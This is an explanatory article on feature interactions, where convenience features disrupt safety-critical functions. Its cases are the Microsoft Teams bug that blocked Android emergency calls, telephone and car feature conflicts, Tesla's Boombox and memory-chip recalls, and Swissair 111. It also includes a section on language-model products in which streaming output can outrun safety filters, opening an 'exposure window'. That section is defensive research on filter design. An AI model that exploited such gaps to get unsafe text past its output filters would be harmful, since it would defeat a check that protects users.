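# How convenience features interfere with safety-critical functions in AI products

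## What feature interaction is

A feature interaction occurs when the presence or action of one feature of a product changes how another feature behaves. Telephone companies were the first to encounter the problem, after computers took over call switching in the 1960s. It now occurs in cars, aircraft, mobile phones and products built on language models. Many interactions are harmless and some are useful, but an interaction is dangerous when an optional feature, such as entertainment, logging or a connected app, disrupts a function that people rely on for their safety. In a well-documented case from late 2021, Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and meeting app, could prevent an Android phone it was installed on from calling the emergency services.

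### The emergency-call fault of 2021

On November 26, 2021, a Reddit user described a failed call to 911 from a Google Pixel 3. According to Android Authority's *Weird Pixel 911 calling bug caused by Microsoft Teams* (2021), the phone froze after one ring, with the call still running in the background and a notice that the user's location had been sent to emergency services. Google reproduced the fault and replied on Reddit in December. In the reply, quoted in Endicott's *Microsoft Teams app blocks 911 calls on Android, Google issues guidance* (2021), Google attributed the failure to an "unintended interaction" between Teams and Android. The fault could occur on phones that had Teams installed but no user signed in to it. Google knew of one user report at that point.

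The chain of events starts with Android's phone accounts, which Android Developers' *PhoneAccount* defines as distinct methods of placing or receiving calls. A SIM card has one, and a calling app registers another if its calls are to appear in the phone's normal dialler. One per app is usually enough, but Teams created a new one every time the user opened the app when it was not already running (a cold start). Kuba Wojciechowski and Mishaal Rahman, a former editor of the developer site XDA, worked this out, and Engadget's *Microsoft fixed a Teams bug that prevented 911 calls on Android* summarises their finding. The surplus accounts could pile up for a long time. APKMirror's *PhoneAccount Abuse Detector 1.1*, the download page of a tool that counts them, gives an example in which Teams had added 380.

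The surplus phone accounts did no visible harm until somebody dialled an emergency number. Android then sorted the accounts to decide which to try first. If two accounts tied on every other criterion, the code compared their hash codes, whole numbers that the software assigns to each account, by subtracting one from the other. A negative result put the first account ahead of the second.

Subtraction is a risky way to compare hash codes. Java, the programming language used here, stores them in 32 bits, so the largest value is 2,147,483,647, and a result outside the range wraps round to the other end and changes sign. If three accounts have the hash codes −1.5 billion, 0 and 1.5 billion, subtraction correctly puts the first before the second and the second before the third. The first minus the third should be −3 billion, but that does not fit in 32 bits, so the computer stores 1,294,967,296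 instead. Because this result is positive, the third account is placed before the first, and no order can satisfy all three comparisons.

Java's standard sorting routine can sometimes detect a contradiction of this kind. It then throws an exception, an error signal that halts the task unless other code handles it (*Tidbits #2 from JCrete 2022*, 2022). *AndroidBugPOC.java* (jwoglom, 2021), a short program that imitates Android's sort, produced the same exception. Nothing in the emergency-call code handled the exception, and the CVE Program's public register of software flaws lists this as the reason a phone could lose access to emergency calling "in rare instances" (*CVE-2021-39659*, 2022). Android Police reported that the freeze became more likely as the list of accounts grew.

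Microsoft and Google both issued fixes. Microsoft (2021) described the fault as an Android issue and released a version of Teams that no longer triggered it. At Google, Sharma changed a single line in *Fix sorting issue during emergency call attempt*, replacing the subtraction with a comparison that cannot overflow. Gunn, in *Filter self managed phone accounts out when finding emergency accts*, removed accounts belonging to apps that manage their own calls from the emergency list, since Android would never place an emergency call through one of them. Stuart later capped each app at ten accounts, in *limit TelecomManager#registerPhoneAccount to 10; api doc update*. It is less clear how many phones were exposed, because the CVE entry lists Android 10 to 12, while in *Critical update required for your phone* Google warns owners of phones running Android 8 or later.

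Teams, an ordinary app, could block an emergency call without any control over emergency calling, because it added entries to a list that emergency calling also read. Each side had a defect that was easy to miss in isolation. Teams could run with hundreds of spare accounts, and the faulty subtraction in emergency calling mattered little while the list was short.

### Features, functions and roles

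Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, worked on this problem in telephone software. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose, and a system as a base to which developers add one feature after another. The software engineer Jo Atlee offers a more formal test. Suppose that feature F1 on its own satisfies its specification Φ1, and that F2 on its own satisfies Φ2. In the notation of Atlee (2011), in *Feature Interactions*, the two interact if

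F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ Φ1 ∧ Φ2

that is, if the combination of the two features fails to satisfy both specifications together. In the Android case Φ1 might read "an emergency call goes through" and Φ2 "Teams can place and receive calls". With both features on the phone, the first specification no longer held.

The test catches broken specifications, but many interactions are deliberate. A child lock, for example, is meant to change what the power windows do. Zave complains that most of the literature treats all interactions as bad, and adds that the line between good and bad is often subjective. Narrower terms are therefore useful for safety. A convenience feature is a function that the product could lose and still do its core job safely. A safety-critical function is one whose failure can cause serious harm, such as braking or an emergency call. An interaction failure is a harmful feature interaction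 that would not have occurred without the convenience feature.

These labels describe the role a component plays in a particular product at a given time, and one component can fill both roles. A car's external speaker may play music and also sound the warning that tells pedestrians an electric car is near. This overlap led to Tesla's recall over its Boombox feature. A dashboard screen may show a film or the picture from the reversing camera. In an AI product, the text supplied to a language model can hold a user's saved preferences alongside an instruction never to delete files.

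Machine-learning researchers use "feature interaction" to mean something else. In *How does This Interaction Affect Me*, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, features are the inputs to a prediction model, and they interact when they jointly affect the prediction.

### From telephone exchanges to cars

Telephones were prone to feature interactions because every feature modified the same basic service and the handset offered very few signals. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) works through a conflict over one of these signals, the "flash", a brief press on the switch under the receiver.

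Three-Way Calling uses the flash to set up a conference call. Nancy calls Greg, flashes to get a dial tone, calls John, and flashes again to join all three. Another flash drops John. Call Waiting also uses the flash. If John rings while Nancy is talking to Greg, she hears a tone and can flash to speak to John while Greg waits on hold. If a fourth person rings during the conference call, Nancy's flash could mean "answer the new caller" or "drop John", and the exchange cannot determine which. Griffeth writes that the network usually resolved the ambiguity by turning one feature off, so customers had to learn that certain features they paid for would not work together.

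Other conflicts defeated a protective feature outright. In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Bob's forwarding feature replaces the caller's address with his own, so when Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings. The block works as designed, but it checks an address that the forwarding feature has changed.

By the early 1990s such cases were costing US telephone companies enough that they pressed academics to help. According to Atlee's history, the first workshop on the problem was held in 1992, two engineering journals ran special issues in 1993, and a benchmark followed in 1994. The benchmark, by Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, was a catalogue of known interactions on which researchers could test their detection methods. Contests in finding interactions followed later in the decade.

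The problem spread to cars as they came to use more software. Atlee gives the example of an anti-theft system, which locks the doors and windows and sounds an alarm if anyone touches the car, and an accident-response system, which unlocks the doors after a crash. In principle, a thief could get the car to unlock by kicking it, but engineers find and resolve this conflict during development, as they do most others. Some conflicts are missed, as in the 2010 Toyota Prius. Its regenerative brakes recover energy from the car's momentum, which saves fuel but is not needed for stopping. After the anti-lock system had acted on a rough or slippery road, the braking force fell and the stopping distance grew. Atlee lists 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries, drawing on material from the US road-safety regulator.

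### Why testing features one at a time fails

A manufacturer that tests each of n features alone needs n tests, none of which can reveal an interaction. To cover interactions between two features, it must test n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 pairs for eight features. Griffeth looked at eight common telephone features, including 911, and found 37 specified interactions across 20 of the 28 pairs.

A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, which is still a feasible number to test, and 161,700 groups of three. The number of possible groups of two or more among n features is 2ⁿ − n − 1, which grows exponentially. For a hundred features, it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, too many for any test programme. This figure overstates the danger because many groups of features have nothing in common, although in cars a large share of features depend on at least one other.

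Even testing every pair of features would miss some failures, because behaviour also depends on what happened earlier. A tester who installed Teams on a new phone and then placed an emergency call would probably have seen the call connect, because the surplus accounts had not yet built up. Timing matters too. If cruise control speeds up a car and collision avoidance brakes a moment later, someone has to decide how short the gap must be for the two actions to count as a conflict.

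A deeper difficulty, which Atlee takes from Zave, is that a test needs a statement of the right result. To write one for a combination of features, developers must first decide how the features should interact, and dividing a product into features was supposed to spare them that work. Some designs reduce it. Distributed Feature Composition, the architecture Zave recommends, rules out whole classes of conflict in advance by making features act one after another in a fixed order of priority. But Atlee notes that designers can find the best way to resolve conflicts only when they know the set of features, which they can't when users add features to a running product from an unlimited supply. Phones have worked this way since app stores arrived, and many AI products do now.

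### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, one small piece at a time. It can only take into account the text in its context window, which is limited in size and holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any documents other software has added. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through software tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a file editor. Each tool's result is added to the context window, and the model then produces the next step. To call a tool, the model needs a tool specification, which describes the tool's name, purpose and inputs and also takes up room in the context window.

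These products have safety-critical functions of their own. The model refuses harmful requests, largely because of its training. Approval steps make an agent wait for a person's consent before it deletes files or spends money. Output filters check the model's text before it reaches the user, and access limits determine which files and accounts the agent can touch. Filters and access limits normally run as separate software outside the model. Refusal happens inside the model, so any text in the context window may influence it. An approval step can be a program that blocks the action until somebody clicks a button, or just a sentence in the context window asking the model to wait, and the second kind is much easier to disrupt.

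A convenience feature can affect a safety-critical function only through something that connects them. They may share an output, such as a speaker or a screen, where one sound can mask another or one image can replace another. They may share storage or electrical power, in which case the feature can fill the memory, drain the supply or, as Teams did, clutter a list that a more important function has to read. With language models, they may also share model input, because tool specifications, saved memories and safety instructions all enter the same context window. Finally, one tool may act on data that another supplies, much as Carol's call block acted on the address that Bob's forwarding had substituted for Alice's.

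## Two features that use the same output

In the simplest kind of feature interaction, two features send different commands to one output. The output may be a speaker, a screen or an actuator (a device that turns commands into physical action, such as a brake or throttle). If the output can carry out only one command at a time, the product needs a rule for choosing between them.

### The Boombox recalls

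Electric cars are quiet at low speeds, so pedestrians, especially blind ones, may not notice them coming. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, therefore requires electric and hybrid cars to make an alert sound, under its standard *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016).

Teslas play the alert through an external speaker. In late December 2020, Tesla began releasing a software update that added Boombox, which let owners play preset or custom sounds through the same speaker, even while the car was moving. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-063* (2022) describes Boombox and the alert as "mutually exclusive sounds", which suggests that the alert stopped while Boombox played. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Warning Sound May Be Obscured/FMVSS 141* (2022) describes Boombox as obscuring the alert. Either way, a pedestrian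 might not realise that a car was approaching.

According to Tesla's *Chronology of Noncompliance Determination* (2022), NHTSA first asked about Boombox on January 15, 2021, and Tesla spent the following year defending it as compliant. On January 29, 2022, Tesla decided to recall 578,607 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries and maintained that Boombox could make a car more noticeable. An over-the-air update disabled Boombox in Drive, Neutral and Reverse.

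The first update covered cars with somebody driving, as The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 594K Cars Because 'Boombox' Sounds Obscure Pedestrian Warnings* explains, but not cars using Summon or Smart Summon, optional features that let an owner standing outside the car move it with a phone. On March 23 NHTSA asked whether Boombox still worked during Summon, and eight days later Tesla confirmed that it did. On April 12 Tesla replaced the recall with a new one, described in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-235* (2022). The new recall covered 594,717 cars, including those that already had the first update. All but about 2,900 had the remedy by October 2023, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-235* (2023).

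The first fix listed the driving modes in which Boombox had to stay off. But pedestrians are at risk whenever the car moves, and the list didn't cover Summon, which also moves the car. Testing Boombox with the alert in every gear would have missed this gap, because it appeared only when Summon was in use. A rule that silenced Boombox whenever the car was moving would have covered Summon even if no one had thought of it. A car's features can also change after it is sold. Tesla sent the second update even to cars without Summon because their owners might buy it later. Carmakers separate entertainment software from safety software by safety grade, but that doesn't determine which sound a shared speaker should play.

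### Cruise control against emergency braking

A pedestrian alert should clearly take priority over a novelty sound, but the choice is harder when both commands come from features that drive the car. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps pace with the car in front, overriding a command from automatic emergency braking.

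Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a stationary obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. Emergency braking commands an acceleration of −8 m/s². Cruise control has not reacted to the obstacle and commands +1 m/s². A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a, so emergency braking stops the car in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, 15 metres short of the obstacle. If the car follows the cruise control command instead, it hits the obstacle after 1.9 seconds at almost 22 m/s.

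Under a "last command wins" rule, the car obeys whichever feature sends its command later in each processing cycle. It stops if that feature is emergency braking and crashes if it is cruise control. If the order keeps changing, so that each command applies half the time, the average acceleration is −3.5 m/s². The car would need 57 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. Every test may pass until an unrelated software change alters the order.

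A fixed priority that ranks emergency braking above cruise control gives −8 m/s² every time. But a fixed priority fails when the higher-ranked feature's command is less urgent. In the driving systems that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues studied, emergency braking also returns the car to its earlier speed after the danger has passed. If it commands +2 m/s² to do this while the traffic-sign feature commands −3 m/s² for a stop sign, the car accelerates towards the junction. Sometimes no fixed order is right. When a traffic light is about to turn red and the car in front speeds up to get through, the better command depends on whether the car can still stop safely, which varies with its speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

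Taking the lowest acceleration gives a sensible answer in both numerical cases and needs no ranking. But the car then follows the most cautious command even when that command is wrong. If emergency braking mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, no other feature can override it, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

| Rule | Cruise control +1, emergency braking −8 | Emergency braking +2, traffic-sign feature −3 | Where it fails |
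|---|---|---|---|
| Last command wins | +1 or −8 | +2 or −3 | The result depends on processing order |
| Fixed priority, emergency braking first | −8 | +2 | A minor request from the top feature beats an urgent one from below |
| Lowest acceleration | −8 | −3 | A false alarm always wins |

### Finding conflicts before release

Engineers can look for command conflicts in a design, in source code or in a simulated car. Model checking works on designs. A model checker is a program that explores the states a design can reach and reports whether a stated condition can ever arise. Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce (2008), in *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain*, proposed conditions based on a car's actuators, which number only 10 to 20. If two features request the values X₁ and X₂ for one actuator, they conflict when

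|X₁ − X₂| > d

where an engineer chooses the threshold d. For a throttle setting it might be 10. Another condition catches delayed conflicts, by comparing each request with the previous one and flagging the pair if they differ too much within a set time. Similar conditions cover separate actuators that affect the same quantity, as the brakes and the throttle both affect speed.

Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues were still working on their case studies when they published, so they don't report how many conflicts they found. Their method can only find conflicts over quantities that the engineers have listed. It also assumes that a car's features are fixed when it goes on sale, which was reasonable in 2008 but isn't true of a car that gains Boombox through a software update. Scale is another problem, according to Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, because detailed models of moving cars and pedestrians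 involve continuous calculations that model checkers generally can't handle.

Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, handles large systems better. A modern car may contain more than 100 million lines of code spread over as many as 120 control units. *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software using Lightweight Analysis* (Muscedere, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that extracts simple facts from code, such as which function calls another and which feature sends a message to which. The tool combines these facts to trace indirect effects, then searches for five patterns that often accompany an interaction. It produced 1,444 warnings in Autonomoose, the University of Waterloo's self-driving software, and one of the system's developers judged 10% of them to be probable interactions worth investigating. Even these may not be problems, because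 a path that exists in the code may never run, and a real interaction may be harmless. The tool is meant for systems with tens to hundreds of features, but people must sort through its warnings.

Search-based testing produces actual failures, in simulation. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues applied it to two versions of a driving system from the company IEE. Each had four features (cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking) and a component that chose between their commands. The search varied the starting positions and speeds of the cars and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. It gave each simulated drive a score from 3 down to 0 for every combination of a safety requirement and a branch in the choosing component's code:

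- above 2 if the drive never reached the branch;
- between 1 and 2 if it reached the branch, but the component did not replace the responsible feature's command with a less safe one;
- between 0 and 1 if the component did so without breaking the requirement;
- 0 if the car broke the requirement, for example by hitting the pedestrian.

The program kept the drives with the lowest scores, combined and altered them, and ran the new versions. A drive counted as an interaction failure only if the car passed the same test with the responsible feature running alone. In 12 hours, the search found an average of 5.9 failures in one system and 7.2 in the other. A search that aimed only to run every branch of the code did so, but found 0.4 and 1.8. Code coverage, a common measure of test thoroughness, was therefore a poor guide here. IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures and confirmed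 that all four came from interactions and were new to them.

Each simulated drive can take a few minutes, which limits how many can be run in a search. The four features tested are far fewer than a production car has, and problems may remain even after a search stops finding new ones.

### Resolving conflicts while the car is running

Once engineers find a conflict, they must still decide what the car should do. Writing a separate exception for every combination of features soon becomes unmanageable. *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions* (Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee, 2017) instead attaches one rule to each quantity that features control. The rule for speed takes the lowest requested acceleration, the rule for steering averages the requested angles, and the rule for warnings turns the warning on if any feature requests it. Emergency commands override ordinary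 ones. A new feature that controls an existing quantity needs no new rule.

One simulation study covered 15 driver-assistance features from a list of 22 published by the supplier Bosch. One trial set cruise control to 100 km/h where the limit was 90. When the speed limiter requested a target speed, the car's speed wavered around the limit because the limiter kept reacting to violations after they happened. When it set an upper bound instead, the speed was steadier. The speed rule also received the planned steering angle so that it could slow the car in a bend.

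These rules do not work in every case. If one emergency feature steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and another steers 10 degrees right, averaging the two commands steers straight ahead, toward the obstacle. The method also leaves out features such as anti-lock braking, which need such precise control of one actuator that a general rule would interfere with them. Engineers must still coordinate those features individually.

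Software can also repair code that chooses wrongly between commands. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a program that finds the faulty lines, which may be in several places, and deals with the most severe failures first. The program resolved the interaction failures in two industrial driving systems in under 16 hours. Both systems had only four features, so it is unclear how much longer a full car would take.

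### Streamed replies and output filters

Chat products built on language models have a similar conflict over the screen. Most of them stream their replies, displaying the text as the model produces it. A reply of 400 tokens (the short pieces of text in which models write) takes 10 seconds at 40 tokens per second, and without streaming the user would look at a blank screen until it was finished. Streaming is a convenience feature, since the product could show the same reply once it was complete. The output filter is a safety-critical function, and it often has to process more of the reply before it can determine whether to withhold any of it. Streaming can therefore display text before the filter has finished checking it.

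*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting gap an "exposure window", during which a user may see unsafe text before the filter has reached a decision. Developers using Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, can choose an asynchronous filter, which checks text without holding it back. With this filter, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, or very roughly 170 words of English. The default setting can make streaming slow and jerky. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, gives a solution from users, which is to switch to the asynchronous filter. A developer who only wants smoother text may therefore open an exposure window.

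The earlier a filter can recognise harmful text, the less of it gets through. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models unsafe replies one sentence at a time and recorded when each first raised an alarm. On WildGuardTest, one of five test sets, Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter made for streaming, first raised an alarm at sentence 13 on average, although it had caught 67% of the unsafe replies by the sixth sentence. The team's own filter, also called SentGuard, averaged 2.6 sentences. On Safe-RLHF, another of the test sets, every model averaged under three. These counts include any harmless sentences at the start of a reply, so they overstate how much harmful text a user would have seen.

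Much of SentGuard's advantage came from training on unfinished replies. A version trained only on complete ones took 8.9 sentences on WildGuardTest. Incomplete text can also cause false alarms. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, Llama Guard 3, a filter designed for complete replies, flagged 59% of safe replies at some point before they ended. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both kinds of error to the missing ending, without which a filter may block a sensitive but harmless answer or let a disguised attack through.

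Kavumba and colleagues tried to compensate for the missing ending by predicting it. For each partial reply in their training data, they had four language models write four continuations each, and a separate safety model scored the 16 results for harm. They then trained their filter, StreamGuard, to predict the average score. If 12 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even if the partial reply contained nothing harmful. On 813 unsafe replies, the largest version of StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. The comparable Qwen3Guard-Stream model missed 7.9%. An intervention counts as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the harm occurs, so unless the display is delayed, the user could still read most of that sentence.

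Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes such reasoning as informal and unstructured, and reports that when the text included it, the streaming filter caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases.

Checking more often narrows the window, but an ordinary filter has to reread the reply from the start each time. If it checks a 1,024-token reply after every 32 tokens, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the reply. Filters built for streaming avoid this rereading. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the language model's internal signals and checks every token before release. Reading those signals requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model over the internet usually lack.

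Yu and colleagues use a short delay instead. Their system holds each sentence in a buffer while SentGuard checks it and the language model writes the next one. To estimate the added delay, they replayed replies averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces that each took 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds (16 × 36). Checking during writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because a 10-token piece then takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write and only the final check keeps the user waiting. At 320 tokens per second, the checks began to fall behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

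The user therefore loses little by waiting for each sentence to pass the filter. However, a one-sentence buffer can't take back text it has already released. If a set of instructions becomes recognisably dangerous only at its fifth step, the filter can withhold that step, but the user has already read the first four.

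## Features that share storage or electrical power

In the conflicts over speakers, brakes and screens, two features tried to use one output at the same moment. A convenience feature can also disable a safety-critical function without sending any command, if both depend on the same memory chip or power supply. The convenience feature may wear out the shared part, damage it, or defeat the procedure for switching it off in an emergency. This harm can build up for years before anybody notices.

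### Worn-out memory in Tesla's touchscreens

The large central touchscreen in a Tesla Model S or Model X controls much of the car. In cars built up to March 2018, the computer that runs the screen, called the media control unit, stored its files on an 8-gigabyte flash memory chip. Flash memory holds data without power, but it must erase a block of cells before writing to it again. Each round of erasing and writing, called a program/erase cycle, wears the cells a little.

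Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) describes the effects of accumulated wear on the chip, which is rated for 3,000 cycles. Once the cells wear out and no spare blocks remain, the chip can no longer keep its file system (the index that records where each file is) intact. The display software then fails, and the screen may go blank.

When the screen fails, the driver loses music, maps, the picture from the reversing camera, and the controls for defogging and defrosting the windscreen. In a letter asking Tesla for a recall, NHTSA (2021) wrote that the failure could also silence the turn-signal sounds and the alerts from Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla wrote in its recall report that the exterior turn signals might stop working too.

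Tesla and NHTSA both based their estimates of the chip's life on 1.4 cycles a day. For an 8-gigabyte chip, that means erasing and rewriting about 11 gigabytes a day. At that rate, 3,000 cycles last about 2,143 days, or 5.9 years.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, counts 158,716 cars built with the chip. NHTSA received 15,949 reports of failures, 1,027 directly and the rest through Tesla, mostly as records of replaced units. Nobody had reported a crash or an injury. The recall covered 134,951 cars because it left out those that already had a newer Intel processor.

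Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that every remaining chip would eventually fail. A test on a new car would not have detected the problem. Tesla projected that replacements would peak in early 2022 and be complete, or nearly so, in 2028. By July 2020, 14.2% to 17.3% of the units in 2012–2015 cars had failed, depending on the model year, compared with 1.9% to 4.1% in 2016–2018 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2020) reports rates above 30% for some months of production.

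### Normal wear or a defect?

NHTSA opened its investigation in June 2020 with 11 complaints and asked for a recall on January 13, 2021. Tesla replied two weeks later, in *NHTSA Engineering Analysis 20-003* (2021), that the chips had no defect. The company argued that brakes, lights and tyres also affect safety and wear out, and it cited a 1975 court ruling on General Motors wheels to show that the law does not treat ordinary wear as a defect. It said the chip met the industry standard and lasted about as long as its rating implied. A chip that lasted as long as the car would need roughly twice the expected life, which Tesla called economically, if not technologically, infeasible. Tesla also pointed to the absence of accidents and said that drivers could still operate their cars safely.

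NHTSA considered the failures premature, whatever the chip's rating, because five or six years was too short a life for a part "integral to providing the driver with safety functions". Cars usually stay in service far longer (the average age of light vehicles on US roads was about 12 years). The agency listed earlier recalls in which other manufacturers had dealt with the loss of camera images, defogging and turn signals. Tesla objected that those cases involved software errors, broken parts or breaches of a safety standard, and that the few involving wear had some abnormal cause, such as vibration or water.

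Tesla's comparison with tyres and brakes has a weakness, because drivers and mechanics can check a tyre but an owner had no easy way to see how worn the memory was. The cars did record the wear and report it to Tesla, and a 2020 software update added an alert for the driver one to six months before the expected failure.

Tesla agreed to a voluntary recall while still denying that a defect existed, so NHTSA never had to make its tentative conclusion formal. When the agency closed the case in May 2024, it repeated that the chips had failed prematurely and accepted the recall as a remedy.

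Tesla's recall replaced the 8-gigabyte chip with a 64-gigabyte one. If the car wrote the same amount of data as before and spread it evenly, each cell would go through about 0.18 cycles a day instead of 1.4. Tesla's 2020 software updates mainly dealt with what happened after a failure. They kept the camera picture available and the chimes and exterior lights working, and on later drives the car would set the cabin to 22°C and start defogging the windscreen automatically. Tesla believed that these updates alone removed any safety risk, and 88% of the affected cars in the US had them by late January 2021. NHTSA tentatively found them insufficient, partly because the law requires a recall for a safety defect.

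The larger chip delays the failure. The updates make the safety functions less dependent on storage, so they would help even if the chip failed for a reason other than wear.

### How much of the wear came from logging

The best-known explanation for the wear, which comes from independent repairers, is that Tesla's cars wrote too many logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity. One repairer, Phil Sadow, called the amount of logging "excessive" in a 2018 video quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Troubles* (2019). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in response to the complaints that the problem should be "much better at this point". Jason Hughes, another repairer, replied that he had seen it in cars with software only a couple of weeks old.

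InsideEVs reports that the repairers Hughes and Robert Cotran blamed both larger software updates and unnecessary logging for wearing out the chips. Hackaday (2019) explains that flash memory lasts longest when its controller can spread writes over many blocks, a technique called wear levelling, but Tesla's software had grown so large that it left few blocks free.

Suppose a car writes 2 gigabytes a day. If the controller spreads the writes over all 8 gigabytes of the chip, they use a quarter of a cycle a day, and the chip reaches its limit of 3,000 cycles after about 33 years. If installed software permanently fills 7 gigabytes and the controller reuses only the remaining one, the same writes use two cycles a day there, and those blocks reach the limit after 4.1 years. A new game or map could therefore shorten the chip's life by taking up space, even if it wrote nothing after installation.

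The official documents describe the causes only in general terms. Tesla wrote in its letter that wear was "heavily influenced" by active use of the central display, especially while the car was driving or charging. NHTSA thought wear varied somewhat with the functions each driver used, and noted that part of the storage was used each time the car started. Embedded Computing Design's *Tesla's Failing Vehicles Due to Worn Out eMMCs. What happened?* also lists music streaming as a factor.

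NHTSA (2020) asked Tesla which operations used the memory, what affected daily wear and what the root cause was. The share of wear caused by logging does not appear in the recall request, the closing summary or Tesla's recall report. At least some of the writing to the memory was avoidable, since Tesla's updates included changes to reduce it. The missing figure makes a large difference. If logging caused half of the 1.4 daily cycles, removing it would have extended the chip's life from 5.9 years to 11.7, but only to 6.5 years if it caused a tenth.

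Even 1.4 cycles a day may be too high for a typical car. Embedded Computing Design quotes Tesla's figures of 0.7 cycles a day for nominal use, which implies a life of 11 to 12 years, and 1.5 for the heaviest 5% of users. The failure rates fit the lower figure better. The oldest cars were about eight years old in July 2020, so at 1.4 cycles a day their chips would have been well past 3,000 cycles, yet most still worked. This is weak evidence, because chips can outlast their rating.

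It is unclear whether the Tesla case counts as an interaction failure, because starting and driving the car also wore the chip. Logging and streaming may have caused failures that would not otherwise have happened during a car's working life, or they may only have hastened failures that would have happened anyway.

### The entertainment system on Swissair 111

On September 2, 1998, a fire broke out above the cockpit ceiling of Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11 airliner flying from New York to Geneva. The aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* closely examines an entertainment system that Swissair had added to the aircraft a year earlier. The system offered films, games, gambling and a moving map on a touchscreen at each first- and business-class seat.

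The supplier, Interactive Flight Technologies, made the system but lacked the expertise to fit it to an aircraft, so it hired Hollingsead International to design the wiring and install it. Hollingsead then hired Santa Barbara Aerospace, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorized to certify modifications on the agency's behalf.

In August 1996 Santa Barbara Aerospace wrote to the FAA describing the project and classifying the system as "non-essential, non-required", an industry term for equipment whose failure does not affect safe flight and landing. US rules still required a safety analysis, but the label allowed a lighter one, based on engineering judgement and experience with similar systems instead of calculated failure probabilities. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)*, this typically saves considerable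 time and effort. The FAA asked for two more tests, one of the seat trays and one of how easily the cabin materials burned, and accepted the letter in October.

Hollingsead had not yet decided how to power the system when Santa Barbara Aerospace sent the letter. An MD-11 distributes electricity through buses, shared supply lines that each feed many circuits. The cabin buses serve passenger equipment, and pilots can disconnect them with a switch marked CABIN BUS. In a draft analysis from late August 1996, Hollingsead planned to connect the entertainment system to these buses and noted that the crew could disconnect them by hand. The company then calculated that the cabin buses could not power a system for all 257 seats. It moved the power supplies for first and business class to another bus, 115 V AC Bus 2, which the CABIN BUS switch did not control.

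The safety board's report confirms that the in-flight entertainment system on Swissair Flight 111 drew its main power from AC Bus 2. The original reason for moving it to that bus had weakened by then, because Swissair had cut the system back to first and business class after gambling and other services earned less than expected. The accident aircraft had it at only 61 seats, but nobody had updated the electrical analysis to reflect the smaller installation.

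Nobody sent the FAA a revised letter about the new power source. Neither Hollingsead nor Santa Barbara Aerospace had staff familiar with the MD-11's electrical design. Under Hollingsead's contract with the supplier, the airline was to specify the power connection, but Swissair's detailed specification did not mention it. Swissair assumed its contractors had the necessary knowledge, and they expected Swissair to provide it.

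### Why the crew's switch did not work

The first step on Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin was to turn off the CABIN BUS switch. This was supposed to cut power to everything in the cabin except emergency services, in case one of those circuits was producing the smoke, but the entertainment system stayed connected. The safety board thought it reasonable to expect that Swissair's pilots would have believed the switch disconnected that system too, and called the arrangement a "latent unsafe condition".

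The other ways of turning the system off were no better suited to an emergency. Swissair's specification called for a master switch at the cabin crew's station, but the supplier never installed it. The supplier faced financial penalties when passengers could not use the system and preferred to control it through software. In September 1996 Santa Barbara Aerospace worried that the missing switch might complicate certification, but the safety board found no record of follow-up.

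Swissair's flight operations staff insisted on some way to control the entertainment system from the cockpit, so pilots were told to use a small circuit breaker there. Pulling it stopped the power supplies from sending 48-volt current to the entertainment equipment, but the 115-volt cables feeding the power supplies stayed live. To disconnect those cables at the breaker panel, a pilot had to pull four larger breakers. Contrary to the aircraft maker's usual practice, their labels identified the entertainment system but not the bus that fed it. The labels would not have shown a crew in a smoke-filled cockpit that the CABIN BUS switch did not cut power to those cables.

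### What the investigators found about the fire

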